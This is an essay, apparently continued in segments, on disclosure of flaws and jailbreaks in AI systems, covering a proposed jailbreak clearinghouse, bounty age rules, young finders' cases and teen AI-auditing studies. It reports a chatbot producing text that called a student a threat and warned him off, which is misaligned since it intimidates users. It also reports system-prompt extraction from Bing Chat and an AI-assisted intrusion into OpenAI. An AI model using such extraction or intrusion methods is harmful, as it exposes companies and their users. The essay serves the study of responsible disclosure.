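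Everyone who judged Amazon's report had interests that others could question. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money from the suspension, and its reasons for testing Fable remain unclear. It said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. ITPro notes that the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had named a supply-chain risk. An official also objected to the choice of reviewer, complaining to Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat".

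It makes sense to divide the judgment according to what each party knows. The finder knows what she typed and saw, and the company can compare her account with its logs. Outside experts are better placed to judge severity because they can check what attackers could already do without the flaw and aren't selling the product. The company knows how to repair its model. A government may have secret information about attackers and can force a company to act, which is good reason both to let it withdraw a model and to limit that power.

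Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process. That would suit Anthropic, because the model could stay on sale during the process. But its complaint is reasonable, since a company given 90 minutes and no details has little chance to correct a mistake. An emergency order could take effect at once and expire after a few days unless the government showed its evidence to an independent reviewer.

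A finder's connections can matter more than how dangerous the flaw is. The export controls came about a day after Amazon's first calls, while SpaceXAI sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply to a report involving a chemical weapon. Even an established tester has limited influence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests many models before release, and that companies listen to it but dispute how serious its findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

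A finder with no institution behind her can still ask a company to explain its assessment of her finding. If it tells her that other chatbots do the same thing, she can ask which ones it tested, on what questions and how many times. If the company answers in writing, a coordinator can check what it says. A refusal to answer doesn't prove that she is right, but she can mention it if she later publishes.

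### The proposed clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over much of this work. It would have four functions:

- accepting reports from users and researchers all year, after checking who they are
- grading every report by the same standard, with outside specialists to examine dangerous answers
- notifying all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, setting a limited embargo and helping developers share fixes
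- paying and crediting finders after the embargo, and publishing figures on the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time each model's developer took to fix them

Until it exists, they want companies to let finders appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only if its leaders approved, and it would have to include the case in published statistics.

A common grade might have helped with Fable, because the clearinghouse could have repeated Anthropic's comparison and tried the harder tasks. But the clearinghouse would have had to work very quickly, and Amazon could still have called the White House first. A grade might have been more useful in the following weeks, when the two sides were negotiating without a neutral assessment.

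Staffing the clearinghouse could be expensive. If it received 1,000 reports a month and spent an hour on each, it would need about six full-time employees for the first reading alone. Biologists would then have to examine any dangerous answers. If only 5% of the reports were real, slightly above the highest share curl saw in its worst period, 950 of those hours would go to false alarms. Under the proposal, developers would pay for the bounties. If they also paid the staff, the clearinghouse would have a reason to avoid offending them, though fixed contributions agreed several years ahead would reduce that pressure.

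Secrecy is a harder problem because the clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many leading models, and a thief could steal them all by breaking into one organization. The clearinghouse could delete the prompts after a fix, but then it couldn't check whether they worked on the next model. If it told governments at the same time as developers, a company might fear, after June, that an export order would arrive before its engineers had read the report. Governments could also keep a jailbreak for their own use. The clearinghouse should therefore publish a list of the agencies it notifies and send them the working prompt only when they need it.

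Developers would help write the grading standard and could choose whether to join, so finders may doubt that the grades are independent. A developer could also ignore a high grade. CERT/CC can put pressure on an unwilling software company because it publishes vulnerabilities after 45 days. A clearinghouse couldn't responsibly publish a universal jailbreak, so it could publish only the company's name, the grade and the number of days without a fix. That might still worry a company whose customers read the list.

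Barton-Cooper and Gleave would require identity checks and limited NDAs for everyone who submits a report to the clearinghouse. These requirements are sensible for people who want to discuss biological weapons, but they would put off a pupil who has no identity document or fears getting into trouble. Such a pupil needs an independent judge more than Amazon does. The clearinghouse could accept a first report from anyone and check identities only before paying a bounty or sharing dangerous material. It would deal only with jailbreaks, so the student with the cold would still need someone else to settle her dispute with the pharmacy.

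### Six Microsoft vulnerabilities

A common grade would have done little to resolve a 2026 dispute involving Microsoft, because the company accepted that the flaws were real. In April, a researcher calling himself Nightmare Eclipse began publishing unfixed vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products, with working attacks. He had published six by late May. Attackers used the first three in real intrusions, according to The Record.

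Microsoft and the researcher disagreed about whether he had reported the vulnerabilities to the company before publication. In *A shared responsibility* (2026), posted on 27 May, Microsoft said nobody had shared the details with it first. It called such publication "never justifiable" and said its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". According to Simpson's *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), the researcher said he had reported the vulnerabilities and that Microsoft had deleted the account he used for reporting.

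Other researchers took Microsoft's post as a threat. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with it, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft then said it did not intend to pursue people for doing or publishing security research, but would still work with the police when someone broke the law and harmed its customers.

Simpson, a former federal prosecutor, argues that companies should keep the language of criminal law out of disclosure disputes. He cites a National Telecommunications and Information Administration survey in which 60% of researchers gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company. But 92% said they had used some form of coordinated disclosure, so the fear doesn't stop most of them. A survey of researchers is likely to miss beginners who gave up because they were frightened.

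Barton-Cooper and Gleave present the case as a warning to companies against making excessive legal threats or breaking their promises. But Microsoft's post can't have provoked the six publications, which all came before it. The researcher was also less of an outsider than people had assumed. In September he said he had worked at the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles vulnerability reports, according to Burnel's *Windows Zero-Days* (2026). By his own account, a court had upheld his dismissal. Xakep's *Nightmare Eclipse раскрыл свою личность и опубликовал новый 0-day-эксплоит* (2026) reports that he also admitted lying about Microsoft suing him.

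That admission makes his story about the deleted account harder to accept without documents. It doesn't prove Microsoft's version or affect whether the vulnerabilities were real. Publishing working attacks exposed customers who had no part in the dispute, regardless of who was right about the earlier reports.

In a dispute over a finding, a beginner without records would have only her word against the company's. She should keep copies of everything she sends through a reporting website, with dates and report numbers, because she may lose access to her account. If she also sends the report to a coordinator, someone outside the company will have a dated copy.

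A pupil who reports a flaw should also save a copy of the company's safe harbor, its legal protections for independent researchers, because the company may later remove them. In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found flaws in Voatz, a voting app used in several US elections. Simpson writes that Voatz denied the findings and removed these protections. Some of the people involved said Voatz had reported one researcher to the FBI. HackerOne then removed Voatz from its platform. The researchers' affiliation with a well-known university didn't prevent the denial, and a pupil without a copy of the safe harbor would find it even harder to show what the company had promised.

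### When proof becomes an intrusion

Finders who expect a company to doubt them have a reason to collect more evidence, which can mean going further into its systems. On 25 July 2026, researchers at the security startup Hacktron AI got into at least one OpenAI employee's account and reached the company's private code. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* mentions one employee's account, while Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* mentions several. To prove they had reached the code, the researchers submitted a proposed change to it. They say they then stopped and reported what they had found, without studying or downloading any code.

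OpenAI thanked the researchers and paid $6,500. It fixed its part of the problem in about 14 hours, according to India TV News' *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems*. The researchers waited until September to publish their account.

The researchers worked under OpenAI's bug bounty, according to NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*. The bounty covered only OpenAI's own systems, but the researchers also used a flaw in Discourse, the third-party software that runs OpenAI's public forum. The bounty payment shows that OpenAI was satisfied with the result, but not that OpenAI or the maker of Discourse had permitted every step in advance.

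The researchers had good reason to go beyond the forum. They found a weakness in OpenAI's own login system only after using the flaw in Discourse, and a report about the forum alone would have left out the route to the company's code. Many companies also reject reports that don't demonstrate impact.

However, the accounts belonged to employees who had not agreed to the test, and they might have contained private conversations. OpenAI also had to rely on its logs and the researchers' word that they had copied nothing. Once the researchers could enter one account, OpenAI's staff could have worked out what else that account gave access to. The proposed change to the code was vivid proof, but OpenAI probably learned little from it that it couldn't have learned from a list of the account's permissions.

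A finder should stop testing when the company could do the next test more safely. By this rule, the student may ask about her cold remedies a third time, because another wrong answer does no harm, but the parent who saw a classmate's chats shouldn't open a second child's chats. If a company refuses to check, the finder should take the existing evidence to a coordinator instead of collecting more.

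The rule also matters for jailbreaks, because more convincing proof usually means a more dangerous answer stored on the finder's own computer. The company can run the prompt itself under controlled conditions.

Hacktron also had advantages that a pupil lacks. Its researchers were professionals with access to a version of Claude for qualified security practitioners, and in the same two-month project they found flaws affecting Slack, Zoom and Meta. OpenAI had good reason to believe them when they said they had stopped. If a pupil left the same traces in the same accounts, the staff would see an intruder, and she would have no company or record of earlier work to support her explanation.

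If the homework company tells the parent that it can't find a leak and asks her for more examples, she should not go looking for them. She can reply, "I opened my son's saved chats at 17:10 on 3 November and saw another pupil's. Please check your logs to see whose chats your site sent to his account."

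## Age limits, consent and past cases of young finders

In the homework-site example, a parent saw the classmate's chats and reported the leak in her own name. Suppose her 15-year-old son had seen them first and wanted to report the leak himself. He could face separate age limits for holding an account on an AI product, joining a reporting platform, agreeing to keep a finding confidential, and receiving payment. Companies set these limits for different reasons, so he may meet some but not others.

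At OpenAI and Anthropic, the age limits for using AI and for receiving bounty payments fit together badly. OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT from the age of 13, or later if their country sets a higher minimum, and anyone under 18 needs a parent's permission. Its *Europe Terms of Use* also tell minors to ask a parent to read the terms with them. But OpenAI's security bounty follows Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, which restrict payment to adults, and OpenAI set no age limit of its own in the bounty's November 2025 version. The newer safety bounty is also on Bugcrowd, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

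Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms, by contrast, require Claude users to be at least 18, while HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's public bounty program, accepts younger people if their parents agree. The 15-year-old can use ChatGPT but can't collect a bounty for finding a flaw in it. He could perhaps collect one for a flaw in Claude, unless Anthropic's own rules exclude him, but he isn't allowed to have the account he would need to look for the flaw.

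Under Bugcrowd's standard terms, a 15-year-old who sent the same report as Uzonyi about a stranger's medical record would not have been paid, although the flaw would have been just as serious.

Age limits on accounts can also discourage honest reports. A 12-year-old who tells OpenAI about a flaw in ChatGPT has to reveal that he was using it below the minimum age, and may expect to lose his account. A parent can describe the flaw without sending the child's login details, although the company may need them later to find the conversation in its logs.

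### What six reporting programs require

Intigriti is a European bounty platform similar to HackerOne and Bugcrowd. Microsoft, Meta and Google run their own programs.

| Program | Minimum age | What an adult does |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | 13 | Agrees to the terms for the minor and claims any bounty |
| Bugcrowd | 18, or the local age of majority, for payment | May arrange for a minor to join a Bug Bash, an organized testing event |
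| Intigriti | 16 | Gives permission if the finder is under 18 |
| Microsoft | 14 | Gives permission and may receive the bounty |
| Meta | 14 | Gives permission |
| Google | None stated in its rules of February 2025 | Nothing stated |

Finders do much the same work for every company, so the range of minimum ages, from 13 to 18, mostly reflects how much legal trouble each company is willing to take on.

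HackerOne (2026) requires minors to disclose their status in writing and may ask for confirmation that their parents have agreed. Everyone who registers must also declare that they are doing business under their own name, for example as a self-employed person, or that they work for a business. HackerOne welcomes minors, but it wrote the form with professionals in mind, so the declaration is a poor fit for a school student with one leak to report.

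At Microsoft, a minor must email the bounty team for a Minor Consent Form. If the report earns money, the finder has 30 days after Microsoft validates it to return a US tax form, even if he lives outside the US. That leaves little time for parents who hear about the report only after it has earned a bounty. Microsoft may pay a parent instead, in which case the parent signs the forms and the bounty counts as the parent's taxable income.

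Google excluded minors when it launched its bounty in 2010. By February 2025 it had dropped that exclusion from its main rules and warned only that local law might add restrictions. Google's *Frequently asked questions* doesn't mention age either. A pupil can't tell whether Google would pay him, so he should ask before counting on the money. Google also offers to give a reward to charity and may choose to double the donation. This might suit a family that doesn't want the money, though the pupil would still need to ask whether his age matters.

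Payment usually ends a finder's anonymity. HackerOne allows pseudonyms, but before it pays anyone it can require a name, home address, nationality, tax number, identity document and photograph. If the finder refuses, HackerOne may give the reward to a charity of its choice. Some families will reasonably decide that a small reward is not worth a scan of their child's passport. HackerOne has also begun checking identities before it accepts reports, so these families may prefer to email the AI company directly.

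### When an adult sends the report

Reporting rules can prevent a parent from registering an account for a child or submitting the child's finding through the parent's own account. HackerOne forbids members to have someone else create an account for them, or to use the platform for another person's benefit. Bugcrowd forbids using someone else's account, and Microsoft requires submitters to confirm that the work is their own.

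These rules probably target people who evade bans or trade in accounts, and a company has little reason to punish a mother who says she is reporting for her child. She should say so at the start: "My son, who is 12, found this problem, and I am reporting it for him." An ordinary email to the company avoids most of the difficulty, because she doesn't have to register or claim a reward.

If a teacher at a state school reports a pupil's finding to Microsoft in her own name, the pupil's reward could go to the school. Microsoft pays bounties earned by government and education employees to their employer, and only after someone there has signed a letter accepting the gift. A child whose parent works for Microsoft can't take part in the bounty program.

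Confidentiality rules may also make it harder for a pupil to get help. Microsoft forbids participants from disclosing a submission to third parties while it works on a fix, with no explicit exception for teachers. It requires parents' permission, so it must expect them to know something. The safest course is to involve any adult who is helping before sending the report, name them in it, and ask Microsoft to confirm that they may see the replies.

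Someone also has to watch for replies, because Bugcrowd may close a report if the finder doesn't answer a question within seven days. A pupil could easily miss that deadline during exams or a school trip, and his parents can't log in for him because shared accounts are banned.

### Confidentiality without an NDA

A minor can take on a duty of secrecy without signing anything called an NDA. Under HackerOne's general terms, anyone who joins agrees not to pass on its customers' confidential information. Bugcrowd treats every submission as confidential unless the program's own rules differ, including reports rejected as duplicates or as outside the program.

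OpenAI's security bounty excludes hallucinations and jailbreaks, so OpenAI will reject a pupil's report of a false answer about medicine. By submitting it, the pupil may still have lost the right to warn people about the problem. For finders who want to keep that right, Bugcrowd advises reporting out-of-scope problems directly to the company. OpenAI has a separate form for bad answers, which is the right place for this report in any case.

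Bugcrowd also requires finders to transfer the rights in their test results to the company. A pupil who hopes to use a finding in a science project should get permission before submitting it to Bugcrowd, since they may not be free to present the results later.

Microsoft lets finders describe their work in general terms once it has fixed a vulnerability, but they must wait another 30 days before publishing details that would help attackers. Anyone who sets Microsoft a deadline for the fix loses the bounty. If the leak had been in a Microsoft product, the parent's 49-day timetable would have lost her family the bounty. She might still have been right to set it, because other children's privacy matters more than a bounty.

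### Why a minor can often cancel a contract

In the United States and England, a minor can make a contract but can usually cancel it before reaching the age of majority or within a reasonable time afterwards. The minor's age doesn't give the other party the right to cancel. The rule protects young people from bargains they don't understand. It has exceptions, such as contracts for food and other necessities, and English courts uphold some contracts for work or training that benefit the minor overall.

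Under German law, by contrast, a contract that a child aged 7 to 17 makes without their parents' permission normally has no effect until the parents approve it. Contracts that bring the child only legal advantages are exempt, but an NDA would need the parents' consent because it imposes a duty to stay silent.

Minors' right to cancel contracts gives companies a good reason to keep them out of some programs. Suppose a 16-year-old signs an NDA, receives secret test questions about biological weapons, finds a jailbreak and then cancels the contract. He still knows the questions but may no longer be bound to keep them secret. A parent's signature may give the company a claim against the parent, but whether it stops the child from cancelling depends on local law and the kind of contract.

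A minor who cancels a contract may not be able to keep its benefits. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2008), high-school students sued the company behind Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that their schools made them use. They argued that, as minors, they could cancel the agreement they had clicked to accept. A federal court in Virginia disagreed, because they had already taken the agreement's benefits and couldn't keep them while rejecting its conditions. The appeals court later decided the case for the company on copyright grounds without ruling on this point.

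By the same reasoning, a boy who cancels an NDA but keeps the bounty would be in a weak position. He might also lose the company's promise not to sue him for his testing, which is often part of the same terms. Computer access laws would still apply to him. It is therefore risky for a pupil to sign an NDA expecting to get out of it later.

It also seems wrong for a company to ask a child for a promise that adults would hesitate to give. If a child finds a leak by accident, the company only needs to ask him, briefly and in words he can understand, to keep the details private until a certain date. He may well keep to that more faithfully than to a ten-page agreement he hasn't read.

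### What children's privacy law requires

The limit of 13 comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a US law of 1998. It applies to commercial websites and apps aimed at children under 13, and to other services that know they are collecting personal information from a child of that age. Names, email addresses and photographs all count. In general, the service must:

- tell the parents what it wants to collect and why
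- get their consent in a way that makes it likely a parent gave it
- let them see the information and have it deleted
- keep it secure, and only for as long as necessary

HackerOne says the act restricts what information it can collect. A bounty platform needs a lot of information about its members, and few of them are as young as 11, so refusing young children is cheaper than building a system for parental consent.

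But COPPA doesn't forbid children to report flaws or require companies to ignore their reports. Under one exception, a company may use a child's email address to answer a single request without first getting a parent's consent, if it uses the address for nothing else and then deletes it. A company could therefore write back to a 12-year-old, "Thank you for telling us. Please don't test this again, and ask a parent to contact us." A company that chooses not to prepare a reply for children is making a poor choice if the child has found a real leak.

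When an online service relies on consent to use personal data, European Union rules let children give that consent themselves from age 16 by default, but each country can lower the age to 13. This is one reason the minimum age for an AI account can differ between countries.

Privacy rules also affect what evidence is available for a report. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* tells developers who build on the company's models not to process personal data of children under 13 unless they first set up "zero data retention", which means OpenAI doesn't keep the conversations after processing them. This protects children's privacy, but if an 11-year-old sees what looks like a stranger's details in a study app, OpenAI may have no stored copy to search. The app's maker might have one. The child's note of the time and the first few words then matters much more, and an adult should send it to the app's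 maker quickly, before that copy is deleted too.

### The age of criminal responsibility

The minimum age for criminal charges is separate from these limits. It is 10 in England and Wales, 12 in Canada and 14 in Germany. In the United States it depends mostly on the state, and many states set no minimum age for juvenile court proceedings. A 12-year-old in London is too young to join HackerOne but can be charged under the Computer Misuse Act.

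A child who has reached the minimum age won't necessarily be punished like an adult. In Germany, a court must also find that a 14- to 17-year-old was mature enough to understand that the act was wrong and to behave accordingly. Youth courts in all three countries put more weight on rehabilitation than adult courts do, and prosecutors can decide that a case isn't worth bringing. A charge seems very unlikely for a child who saw a stranger's chats by accident and told his parents the same day.

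A child below the minimum age of criminal responsibility can still face consequences. The police may talk to the family, and a company can close the child's account. Schools can discipline pupils of any age without proving a crime, so a school may punish a pupil for breaking its computer rules even when the software company is grateful for the report.

### Families and pupils whom nobody answered

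Well-known cases show what can happen to young finders but not how often it happens. News outlets report when police arrest a student or a teenager wins a prize, but not when a pupil emails a company that quietly fixes the problem, or when the pupil gives up. Most of the known cases also concern ordinary software rather than AI systems, and several of the students were legally adults.

In January 2019, a 14-year-old in Arizona started a group call on Apple's FaceTime to talk with friends while playing a video game. He found that he could hear a friend's surroundings before the friend answered. His mother, a lawyer, tried to report the flaw to Apple by phone, email, fax and social media. Apple's staff told her to register as a developer to file a bug report, which she did.

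More than a week after the discovery, news of the flaw spread online, and Apple switched off group calls the same day. It later apologized, thanked the family, credited the boy by name in its security notes and said it would pay the family and contribute to his education.

The family did almost everything right. An adult handled the report, and her early public posts revealed the effect of the flaw but not how to reproduce it. Parental consent was not an obstacle, and a lower minimum age for bounties would have changed nothing. The problem was that Apple's customer support had no good way to recognize a serious report from an ordinary customer and pass it on. A support worker who knew whom to call might have saved a week.

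As a high-school student in Massachusetts, Bill Demirkapi found flaws in school software made by Blackboard and Follett that could have exposed the records of millions of students and teachers. By his account, Follett did not respond when he tried to report them. He then used one of the flaws to send a message to people throughout his school district, and his school suspended him for two days. The companies fixed the flaws, and in 2019, aged 18, he described his work at DEF CON, a large hacking conference in Las Vegas.

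By sending the message, he proved that the flaw was real, but he also used the flaw on people who had nothing to do with the dispute. A two-day suspension was a fairly mild response. The school could have avoided this if someone there had taken up the report earlier, because a software company is more likely to answer a paying district than a teenager.

### Students who went back or set a deadline

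In October 2012, a 20-year-old computer science student at Dawson College in Montreal was working with another student on a mobile app for the college's student portal when they found a flaw that exposed students' personal information. Many Quebec colleges used the same software, made by the company Skytech, and press reports put the number of people affected at about 250,000. The two told the college's head of information services, who, the 20-year-old said, congratulated them and promised that the college and Skytech would fix it.

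Two days later, the student ran a program that scans websites for vulnerabilities, to see whether the flaw was still there. Skytech noticed, and its president called him. The student said the president threatened him with arrest unless he signed an NDA. The president denied making threats but acknowledged mentioning the police and legal consequences. The college expelled the student for unprofessional conduct after 14 of the 15 professors in his department who voted supported expulsion. When the case became public in January 2013, Skytech offered him a job, but the college stood by its decision.

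The student's reason for checking was understandable, since he had been told of a fix and his own data was at risk. But an automatic scan can disrupt a live system, and nobody had agreed to it. He could have asked Skytech to confirm the repair. Expulsion was still a very harsh penalty for a student who had just reported a serious leak under his own name. A warning and a written rule about further testing would have protected the portal just as well. At 20, he was too old to cancel the NDA as a minor.

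In Malta, three university students examined FreeHour, an app that students use to compare timetables, and found a vulnerability that put users' personal data at risk. In October 2022 they emailed the company about it, gave it three months to fix the flaw before they published, and asked about a bug bounty. The company told the authorities, which it said it was required to do. In November, police arrested the three students, strip-searched them and took their computers.

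The students and a lecturer later faced charges. In 2025, more than two years after the arrests, the Maltese government announced that they would receive pardons. The pardons would end the threat of punishment but wouldn't establish that the students' testing had been lawful.

Many security professionals would find the students' email ordinary, because a three-month deadline and a question about a bounty are both normal. To a small company that has never received such a report, the two together can look like a demand for money backed by a threat. The email might have been better received if it had described only the flaw and been sent through a university office or a national response team. Students can learn caution from this, but it doesn't excuse the response. Officials with a basic knowledge of coordinated disclosure could have telephoned the students before arresting them.

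### Microsoft's 13-year-old researcher

Of these cases, the one that ended best involved a boy Microsoft calls Dylan. According to Microsoft's *Rising star*, his school stopped pupils from creating chats in Teams, the company's program for messages and video calls. He spent nine months teaching himself and looking for a way to restore them, and found a vulnerability that let him take over any Teams group. He reported it at 13, and Microsoft changed its bounty rules to admit researchers of that age.

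Microsoft at first considered Dylan's report about another of its products, the Authenticator Broker service, to be outside its bounty program. After he explained why the flaw mattered, Microsoft acknowledged it and extended the program to cover such reports in future. He sent 20 reports in one summer, having sent six in total before then. By 2025 he had twice been on Microsoft's list of most valuable researchers, and in April that year he came third in a hacking competition at its headquarters.

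Everything publicly known about him comes from Microsoft, as Infopackets' *Microsoft Praises Teenager for Security Research* points out, and journalists seem to have thought it inappropriate to investigate a minor. Jacobs, in *Meet the 17-year-old who helped change Microsoft's bug bounty program*, describes the Teams vulnerability as critical. Microsoft had an obvious interest in publishing a success, and it doesn't explain how it treats young people whose reports are wrong or badly written. The story is good evidence that a large company can work with a 13-year-old and change its rules for him, but weak evidence of what young finders usually experience.

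Dylan's behavior was similar to that of students who got into trouble. He was trying to get around a school restriction, which Microsoft says he did to help classmates stay in touch during the pandemic. An earlier experiment with educational software had already landed him, in Microsoft's words, "in a bit of trouble". A stricter school might have treated his nine months of work as an attempt to break its rules. Microsoft could approve of research on Teams, but it couldn't promise that the school would.

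According to Microsoft, he also had parents, stepparents and grandparents who helped him stay patient when people misunderstood his reports. Many pupils have no adult with the time or confidence to do that. The terms Microsoft updated in November 2026 set a minimum age of 14, so a 13-year-old with the same finding could no longer join the program.

### Students and AI chatbots

The best-known student case involving an AI chatbot dates from February 2023, when Microsoft had just opened Bing Chat to a limited group of testers. Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions and published them on Twitter. Marvin von Hagen, a student at the Technical University of Munich, obtained much the same text by a different method and published it too. Microsoft confirmed to reporters that the instructions were genuine.

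Both students were adults, and neither appears to have faced legal action or discipline from his university. An embargo would have protected very little, because the instructions contained no personal data and publishing them mainly embarrassed Microsoft. Users also learned something about how the company wanted its chatbot to behave. Microsoft didn't open a bounty for Bing's AI features until that October, so the students hadn't agreed to secrecy or given up a reward.

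When von Hagen later asked the chatbot what it knew about him, it produced text describing him as a threat and warning him not to try to hack it again. Von Hagen, an adult, laughed at this and shared it, but a 13-year-old might take it for a message from the company and be too frightened to report anything.

Very few public records exist of school pupils reporting flaws in AI systems in 2025 and 2026. There may be few such pupils, but they would be hard to identify even if there were many. Users get no public credit for a thumbs-down in a chatbot, many bounties exclude the bad answers that pupils are most likely to notice, and companies have good reason not to publish a child's name.

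Crimes are more clearly documented. In February 2025, Tokyo police announced the arrest of three boys aged 14 to 16, whom they suspected of breaking into the systems of the phone company Rakuten Mobile and selling lines they had obtained there. According to the police, the boys had used ChatGPT to improve their program. They weren't reporting a flaw, and their case has little in common with that of a pupil who sees a stranger's chats. But teachers or police officers who have heard only of cases like theirs may suspect wrongdoing when a teenager brings them a screenshot. It will help if an adult comes too, and if they first hand over a dated email showing that the teenager reported the leak the day he saw it.

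## How the norms should change for students

An adult and a dated email will help that teenager, but he has to know to arrange them. Disclosure norms give him little guidance because professionals developed them for each other. The norms are based on six assumptions about what a finder can do, and the finder's age affects how badly each assumption fails.

| Assumption | 12-year-old | 16-year-old | Undergraduate aged 20 |
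|---|---|---|---|
| She can consent to terms | A parent has to agree for her | She can accept some terms, but may be able to cancel them | She can, and they bind her |
| She can judge danger | She may not realize that an answer is dangerous or a name is private | She may see the danger but misjudge how far a post will spread | She can in her own subject, but perhaps not outside it |
| She can bear legal risk | Her family has to deal with the police or the company | She can face charges, usually in a youth court | She faces adult courts and may have no money for a lawyer |
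| She can wait months | Half a year feels very long, and she may tell a friend | Exams or a change of school may interrupt the case | She may graduate and lose her university email account |
| She can negotiate with a company | An adult has to do it | She can explain the finding but needs help with terms | She can, though the company has far more experience |
| She can report independently of her school | The school controls her account and can punish her | The school may also write her references | The university can expel her |

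CodeAI, the education nonprofit long known as Code.org, asks finders in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* to allow at least 180 days before publishing. A pupil who reported a flaw on 10 January would be asked to wait until 9 July, when her class might no longer use the product.

A company's safe harbor also can't protect a student from her school. CodeAI notes that its promise covers only legal claims it controls.

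Young finders still have to avoid harming other people, but adults should take over the duties they can't manage. A 12-year-old only needs to stop and tell someone. A 16-year-old can also write the report and explain it to the company, while an adult handles contracts and deadlines. An undergraduate can run the whole process but should have someone at the university to ask.

### What teenagers found when they tested AI

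People who need help with a report can still be good at finding flaws. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 to "break" an image generator and Google's image search and search suggestions during a two-hour workshop. The teenagers looked for anything incorrect, objectionable or potentially harmful. One girl who crocheted noticed that the stitches in a generated picture made no sense. Another, who knew a lot about sharks, saw that the generator had drawn the wrong species.

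The researchers agreed with all 32 cases in which the teenagers thought they had broken the AI, but the definition included any output the teenagers disagreed with. The teenagers' 20 written reports, made using a form that let them compare images from two prompts, are better evidence. The researchers found real harm in 19 and convincing reasoning in 18. Most participants already had some computing experience, so an ordinary class might do less well.

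The teenagers had a 15-minute lesson on bias between two rounds of testing, and the share of their prompts about matters such as race, gender and occupation rose from 11% to 48%. Solyst and colleagues take this as a sign of deeper understanding, though the lesson had just shown the teenagers examples of that kind. The researchers also warn that such guidance can narrow what young people look for.

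A longer study, *Learning AI Auditing* (Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, 2025), tested whether teenagers could carry out a systematic *audit*, in which testers give a system many chosen inputs and look for patterns in the outputs. The two-week study involved 14 teenagers aged 14 and 15, who used Effect House, TikTok's tool for making filters, to examine the image model behind those filters.

In the first week, small groups tested each other's filters about 30 times each, which was too few for firm conclusions. In the second week, all 14 worked on one question, whether the model reinforced racial and gender stereotypes about jobs. They chose 25 occupations, wrote four prompts for each and tried every prompt on 12 photographs:

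25 × 4 × 12 = 1,200 tests

The researchers then analyzed the same images themselves. Two of the teenagers had reported that 91.7% of the carpenters looked male, and the researchers got 94%. Each occupation had 48 images, so the difference could be a single image.

Five of the six groups also noticed changes in age without being asked to. The researchers knew of no other audit of image bias that had studied age. When they checked, they found that the model had changed a person's apparent age in about 47% of the images and apparent race in 13%.

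The teenagers' results on race were weaker. Only two groups reported any, and one participant said every picture of a rapper showed darker skin than the original. The researchers first tried to measure skin color too, but gave up because they agreed with each other only about half the time. A company could fairly question such a result, whatever the age of the person reporting it.

These teenagers had a lot of help. The researchers combined the teenagers' ideas into the final question, supplied the photographs and built the spreadsheet. Parents or guardians gave consent, the participants used the project's devices and private TikTok accounts, and adults were present throughout. The study is good evidence of what a supervised group can do over 28 hours, but it is not good evidence that a 14-year-old should be left to test a chatbot alone.

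### Should schools invite pupils to test AI?

Pupils already use these systems, so a school can't keep them away from flaws by avoiding the subject. A teacher can show them how to count results, keep records and stop when something private appears. Penn GSE, the University of Pennsylvania's education school, quotes researcher Yasmin Kafai as saying that auditing takes systematic and rigorous work but no programming skill. Pupils who learn these methods would also send better reports.

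Students may still encounter disturbing content even if they ask nothing shocking. *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) describes a workshop in which adults tested chatbots playing a therapist and a history tutor. The models refused openly harmful requests, but some of their answers could have endangered a depressed person, and others could have helped an adult groom a child. A rule against asking for violent or sexual material would not have prevented all of this. In the study by Solyst and colleagues, teenagers who used the auditing form reported surprise and disgust more often than any other emotions.

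Testing can also break an account's terms of use. A teacher who tells a class to get around a chatbot's safeguards may be asking pupils to violate a contract, and some of them may be too young to hold an account. If the class uses the school's account, the company might suspend it and cut off everyone else who uses it.

Students' wish for an audience is harder to control. At the workshop run by Solyst and colleagues, one participant gasped at an election picture and told the others, who began trying similar prompts. Several of the teenagers who tested Effect House chose to present their results as TikTok videos, which are a good way to warn other users about biased filters. But a pupil who has just seen her friends respond well to a surprising discovery may struggle to keep a classmate's leaked messages to herself.

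Companies might also treat pupils as free labor. Solyst and colleagues, who raise this risk, paid their participants $10 an hour. A school shouldn't give up lesson time to check a company's product unless the pupils learn from it and the company agrees to read their findings.

Many teachers would need training first. *You Can Actually Do Something* (Noh, Fields and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that fewer than half of US computer science teachers feel equipped to teach AI. The researchers worked for a year with five experienced teachers, who helped design auditing lessons and then taught them. By the end, the teachers could point to AI harms in their own lives and saw more that they could do about them. But the teachers were volunteers who had already worked with the researchers for years, and the researchers interviewed them about their views without measuring how safely their pupils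 tested AI systems.

Other schools can now start from existing material. *K-12 AI Auditing Lessons* (Butapetch, Fields and colleagues, 2025) offers about two weeks of free lessons for secondary schools. Teachers can use MediaSmarts' *Assessment Rubric* to grade pupils on what they learned from a red-teaming activity.

On balance, schools should invite pupils to look for bias and ordinary mistakes, but not for jailbreaks, private data or dangerous instructions. Pupils should use harmless questions and suitable accounts, and have the provider's permission. The educational benefit is much the same, since comparing how a model draws nurses and carpenters teaches as much about evidence as getting it to describe a weapon.

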